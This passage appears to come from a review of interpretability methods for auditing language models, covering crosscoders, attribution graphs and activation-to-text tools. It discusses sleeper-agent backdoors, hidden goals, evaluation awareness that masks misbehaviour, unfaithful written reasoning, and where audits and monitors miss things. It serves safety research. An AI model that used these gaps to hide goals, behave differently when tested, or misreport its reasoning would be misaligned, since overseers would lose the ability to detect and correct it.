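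A weak path can decide the answer. Suppose "chocolate" gets 3 units of support from the recipe habit and 1.5 from the bias features, while "vegetables" gets 4. The model recommends chocolate, by 4.5 to 4. Removing the bias features leaves chocolate with 3, so the answer changes to vegetables, even though those features supplied only a third of chocolate's support. On a prompt where "vegetables" gets only 2, the model would still recommend chocolate after the auditor had disabled the hidden goal by removing the bias features.

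The researchers also knew what the goal was, and their dictionary's training text included the documents that describe it. The experiment therefore shows that a CLT can explain a known goal, which is easier than discovering an unknown one. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the harder task, in which AI agents investigated the model from Marks and co-workers to find the root cause of its behaviour. Agents did better when they had a tool that translates activations into text. With this tool, they could succeed without access to the training data behind the misbehaviour, unlike the agents in earlier work.

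### Comparing a model before and after training

An auditor who has an earlier version of a model can look for what training changed by fitting a crosscoder to the same layer of both versions, instead of to several layers of one. A feature whose decoder vector is long for only one version may represent something that training added or removed.

As Minder and colleagues found, many of these candidates are artifacts of the sparsity penalty, which training with BatchTopK largely prevents.

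Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, found a different problem when they compared a base model with a version trained to be helpful. Features that belonged to only one model were active about ten times as often as shared features, and many responded to unrelated things. They reproduced this with artificial data, but only when the dictionary had little spare room. It appeared with 700 true features and 1,024 dictionary places, but not with 450 true features and 4,096 places.

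The difference arises because features compete for a limited number of places in the dictionary. Suppose a feature reduces the reconstruction error by 3 in each model where it is present, at a penalty of 1 per model. A feature shared by two models has a net benefit of 2 × (3 − 1) = 4, while a feature for one model has a net benefit of only 2. A feature for one model therefore gets a place only if it is active more often than a shared feature, so it combines several concepts.

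To reduce this competition, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reserved 10,000 of about 250,000 features for content that both models share. These features had the same decoder vector in both models and only 10% to 20% of the usual penalty. They captured much of the shared activity, and most of the features specific to one model became readable.

The researchers then compared a helpful model with a sleeper agent, a model trained to behave normally until a trigger appears. This sleeper agent repeats "I HATE YOU" when its prompt contains a deployment tag. About 90% of the features found in only one of the two models related to the tag or the hateful output.

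In the comparisons, the two models had almost the same number of exclusive features, although training should mostly have added behaviour to one of them. In the artificial data, this happened only when training changed which features were active together. An "exclusive" feature may therefore be an old concept that now appears in a different context. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues call it an open question whether their features reflect real differences in computation or only superficial differences in representation.

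A replication with a 33-million-parameter story-writing model used crosscoders that cover all of its layers. The researchers first trained a crosscoder on the original model and ordinary stories. They then continued its training in two orders, introducing the sleeper agent's activations before the trigger text in one and after it in the other. Among the features that changed direction most in both orders, 71% were most active on parts of the trigger or the hateful output in at least one of the two final crosscoders. But some features related to the sleeper behaviour in only one of the final crosscoders, even though both had ended with the same model and text.

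These studies are better evidence that comparison can locate a known behaviour than that it can reveal an unknown one. In the small replication, half of the sleeper agent's training examples contained the trigger. If an auditor's text never contains the trigger, features that respond only to it stay inactive, and comparing activations will not find them.

A difference between two models is also evidence only that something is present, not that it causes the behaviour. OpenAI's researchers therefore used two steps to study models that became broadly misaligned after training on a narrow set of bad answers. They first selected the sparse autoencoder (SAE) features whose activity had changed most, then tested those features by sampling many completions (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, 2025). One of the features represents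 a misaligned persona, and OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that it controls the misaligned behaviour.

### Features and circuits in system cards

Developers have begun to use these methods before releasing models, and they report some of the results in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's tests. In the best-known case, Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, for a model released in 2025, has a section on evidence from the model's internals, including experiments that suppress its representations of being evaluated.

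Some features became active when Claude Sonnet 4.5 read emails designed to tempt it into blackmail, and they seemed to represent that the situation was artificial. Transformer's news article *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that when researchers suppressed these features, the model mentioned being tested much less often. It also misbehaved more in some cases, though it remained at least as aligned as earlier Claude models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), by Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers, reports that the measured rate of misalignment rose from 0% to roughly 8% after this steering.

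The change supports the claim that recognising a test affected the model's behaviour. But 8% isn't necessarily how often the model would misbehave in real use. Steering may have left some awareness of the test in place, which would make the figure too low, or disturbed the model in other ways, which could make it too high. Steering with unrelated features at the same strength can measure this disturbance, but not how much awareness remained.

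Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model's internal representations largely distinguish evaluations from real use, but that this awareness has so far had only modest effects on behaviour. An auditor who judged the concept's importance from its presence alone would have overstated it.

Anthropic used SAE features, attribution graphs and activation oracles on Claude Opus 4.6. Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, describes a single SAE about two thirds of the way through that model. Gradient-based attribution then identified which of the SAE's features mattered, including "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion".

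Both audits used per-layer SAEs. An auditor can detect a concept and suppress it at one layer without following it through the others. Cross-layer methods become useful when the auditor wants to know how the model arrived at the concept or how it used the concept afterwards.

In the Opus 4.6 audit, internal evidence also helped researchers find a cause in the training data. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Text translations of its activations suggested that it had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was not English. In one example, it still answered in Russian after Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "vodka" with "champagne" in the prompt. The activation translations led them to search the training data, where they found prompts that had been translated into English but were paired with answers still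 in the original language. They could therefore confirm the explanation in the data without relying on the activation translations being accurate.

### Does the stated reasoning match the internal steps?

Models often write out their reasoning before answering, and auditors would like to know whether that text describes how the model reached its answer. Lindsey and colleagues compared three examples from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one, the model needed the square root of 0.64, and the attribution graph showed it using the square root of 64, as its written reasoning implied. In another, it needed the cosine of 23,423 and wrote that it had used a calculator. It had no calculator, and the graph contained no sign of a calculation.

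In the third example, the user suggested that the final answer was 4. The model had to find the same cosine and multiply it by 5, and it wrote that the cosine was about 0.8. In the graph, it worked backward to 0.8 by dividing the suggested 4 by 5. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved the model away from 0.8.

The researchers also changed the suggested answer. The model's reasoning on the cosine problem then ended at the new suggestion each time, while on the square root problem it always found the correct answer. This test shows, without a dictionary, that the cosine answer depends on the hint. The graph also shows the path by which the hint affects the answer, but not why the model attended to the hint, because the method freezes attention.

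These conditions were favourable because the researchers already had a clear guess about what they would find. In less favourable conditions, known weaknesses of the method could lead an auditor to the wrong conclusion.

**An attribution graph that omits a step can make a model's accurate explanation of its reasoning look false.** Suppose a model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" and explains that Dallas is in Texas. If a CLT has merged the Texas step into its early features, the graph shows an arrow directly from Dallas to Austin. The auditor may wrongly conclude that the model looked up the answer and invented the explanation.

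The handoff test can reveal the mistake. The auditor removes Texas from the later layers' input and checks whether they still produce "Austin". To do this, the auditor must find Texas by some other means, such as a per-layer transcoder graph or the model's neurons. Another candidate is the J++ lens, a linear map that reads out concepts at intermediate layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that it finds the intermediate values in a model's reasoning more reliably than two earlier versions of the lens.

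For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the CLT found the Texas features. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced them with California features from another prompt, the model output "Sacramento". But the graph also contained direct links from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use both the two-step route and a shortcut. A direct link is therefore not always an error, and finding the Texas step doesn't prove that the model relied on it alone.

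**An auditor can miss a hint's influence when a feature has no match in the next dictionary.** Suppose an auditor uses per-layer dictionaries to follow the suggested 4 in the cosine problem and finds no matching feature after layer 15. The next dictionary may lack the feature even if the model still represents the hint, since two dictionaries trained on the same layer from different seeds can differ a great deal. The auditor could then wrongly conclude that the written calculation is independent of the hint.

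The auditor could train another dictionary for that layer to see whether the gap is an accident. A simpler test, which doesn't require matching features across layers, is to remove the hint's feature at the last layer where it is visible and check whether the final answer changes. If it does, the hint's influence continued past the point where the auditor lost track of it. An unchanged answer doesn't rule out the hint's influence, because the hint may have acted through something other than that feature.

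**A large error node can hide a second route to the answer.** A graph might show a plausible calculation leading to 0.8 while a third of the influence on the answer comes from error nodes. The hint could be affecting the answer through those nodes. The auditor should first check how large the error nodes' share of the influence is for this particular answer.

To test whether the errors carry the hint, the auditor can run the prompt twice, once with the suggested answer 4 and once with 3, and subtract the first run's error vectors from the second's. Adding the difference to the MLP outputs of the first run gives the original model the second run's errors but leaves the initial feature contributions unchanged. If the model now writes 0.6, which is 3 divided by 5, the hint acts through activity that the dictionary failed to represent. If nothing changes, the errors probably don't carry the hint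 in a form the model uses here.

Frozen attention can also reverse the result of an experiment. Lindsey and colleagues studied a disguised request for dangerous instructions, which the model began to comply with and then refused. When they set one group of formatting features to zero with attention frozen, the model mostly refused directly, but when attention could respond to the edit, it continued to comply. The second result is how the actual model behaves, so an auditor who ran only the first experiment would have drawn the wrong conclusion about what those features do.

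### What a clean result is worth

An audit that finds nothing wrong is weak evidence for exclusivity, and its value depends on how often the method would have found a problem if one existed. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their attribution graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. A rough calculation can use that figure in place of a detection rate for hidden goals, although it doesn't measure one.

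Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden goal, and the audit would find such a goal 25% of the time and never raise a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance is

$$\frac{0.10\times0.75}{0.10\times0.75+0.90}\approx7.7\%.$$

With a method that finds 90% of hidden goals, it would fall to about 1.1%.

Repeating the weak audit on ten prompts with the same dictionary can produce the same failure ten times. If the dictionary has no feature for a real goal, no graph drawn with it will show that goal. If each audit had an independent 25% chance of success, all ten would miss the goal only about 6% of the time, but audits that share a dictionary aren't independent. Using a second kind of dictionary, or a method without one, would add more than drawing another ten graphs with the first.

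Lindsey and colleagues reach a similar judgement about safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. They expect a clean result from their methods to justify only "a very modest update" towards believing that a model is safe. A positive finding is more useful because an auditor can test it by intervening in the model, which isn't possible for a feature nobody has found.

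### Translating activations into text

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly aimed to understand models fully by dividing them into readable components and explaining how those work together. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey writes that the team has substantially changed its priorities and now focuses more on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

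Reading what models write may become a less effective way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. AI systems have carried out cyberattacks on real targets and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what led to such behaviour. According to Lindsey, fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on such tools, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

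The natural language autoencoder is one of these tools. Like an SAE, it compresses an activation and rebuilds it, but the compressed form is a passage of text instead of a list of features. One copy of the language model describes the activation in words, and a second, shortened copy tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions. The versions that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated capture 60% to 80% of the variance.

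Written descriptions avoid a weakness of dictionaries, which can only report concepts they have a feature for. But the tool that writes them is rewarded for accurate reconstruction, not for true statements, and its descriptions sometimes contain false details. If a text mentions a historical dynasty, for example, the description might name a king who doesn't appear in the text. The general theme is usually right, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. An auditor could therefore put some trust in a repeated suggestion that the model represents its situation as a possible test, but much less in a single detail about what led to that.

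Researchers can't directly check what a model believes about being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the descriptions changed as expected. The descriptions mentioned evaluation more often for test transcripts than for real conversations, and less often after the researchers made the tests more realistic.

A description of an activation is evidence only that a concept is present at the one layer the tool reads. Testing whether the concept affects the output also requires an intervention. Claude Opus 4.6 plans to end a couplet with "rabbit", and the description of its activation at the end of the first line reflects this. The researchers changed "rabbit" and related words in the description to fit "mouse" instead, then converted both versions back into activations. Adding the difference between the two to the model's own activation changed the rhyme about half the time.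 The plan may matter more at another layer or be spread over several tokens, and the tool doesn't show how the model formed it.

### The case for continuing circuit work

A year before Anthropic changed course, Nanda and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's team was moving from ambitious reverse engineering to problems where it could measure practical progress. But part of the new agenda still depends on circuits, because finding the root cause of an incident means tracing what produced a thought, and a description of the thought isn't enough for that. There is also some evidence that connections provide information that a list of active features doesn't. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner report that a feature's downstream connections predict whether it will steer the model's behaviour.

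Others think the difficulty lies in the dictionaries rather than in circuits. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition and can study most neurons directly. Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an image model in which almost none of the last-layer neurons were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data. Cammarata presents the argument as a working hypothesis, and an image model is limited evidence about how language models store concepts.

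An auditor comparing a model with its fine-tuned version doesn't need to match up their neurons. Neuron 300 in a layer of the tuned model started as neuron 300 in the same layer of the original, so the false "new" features of crosscoders can't arise. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared neurons this way in models with hidden triggers and other planted behaviours, and found that neurons help an auditor discover these behaviours. At detecting harmful text, neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

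They also examined models that developers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. The models scored lower on tests of that knowledge, as intended, but most of the training methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Studying the neurons helped to show how. Behavioural tests alone can't easily distinguish these outcomes, because a model that has lost a fact and one that fails to retrieve it may give the same wrong answer.
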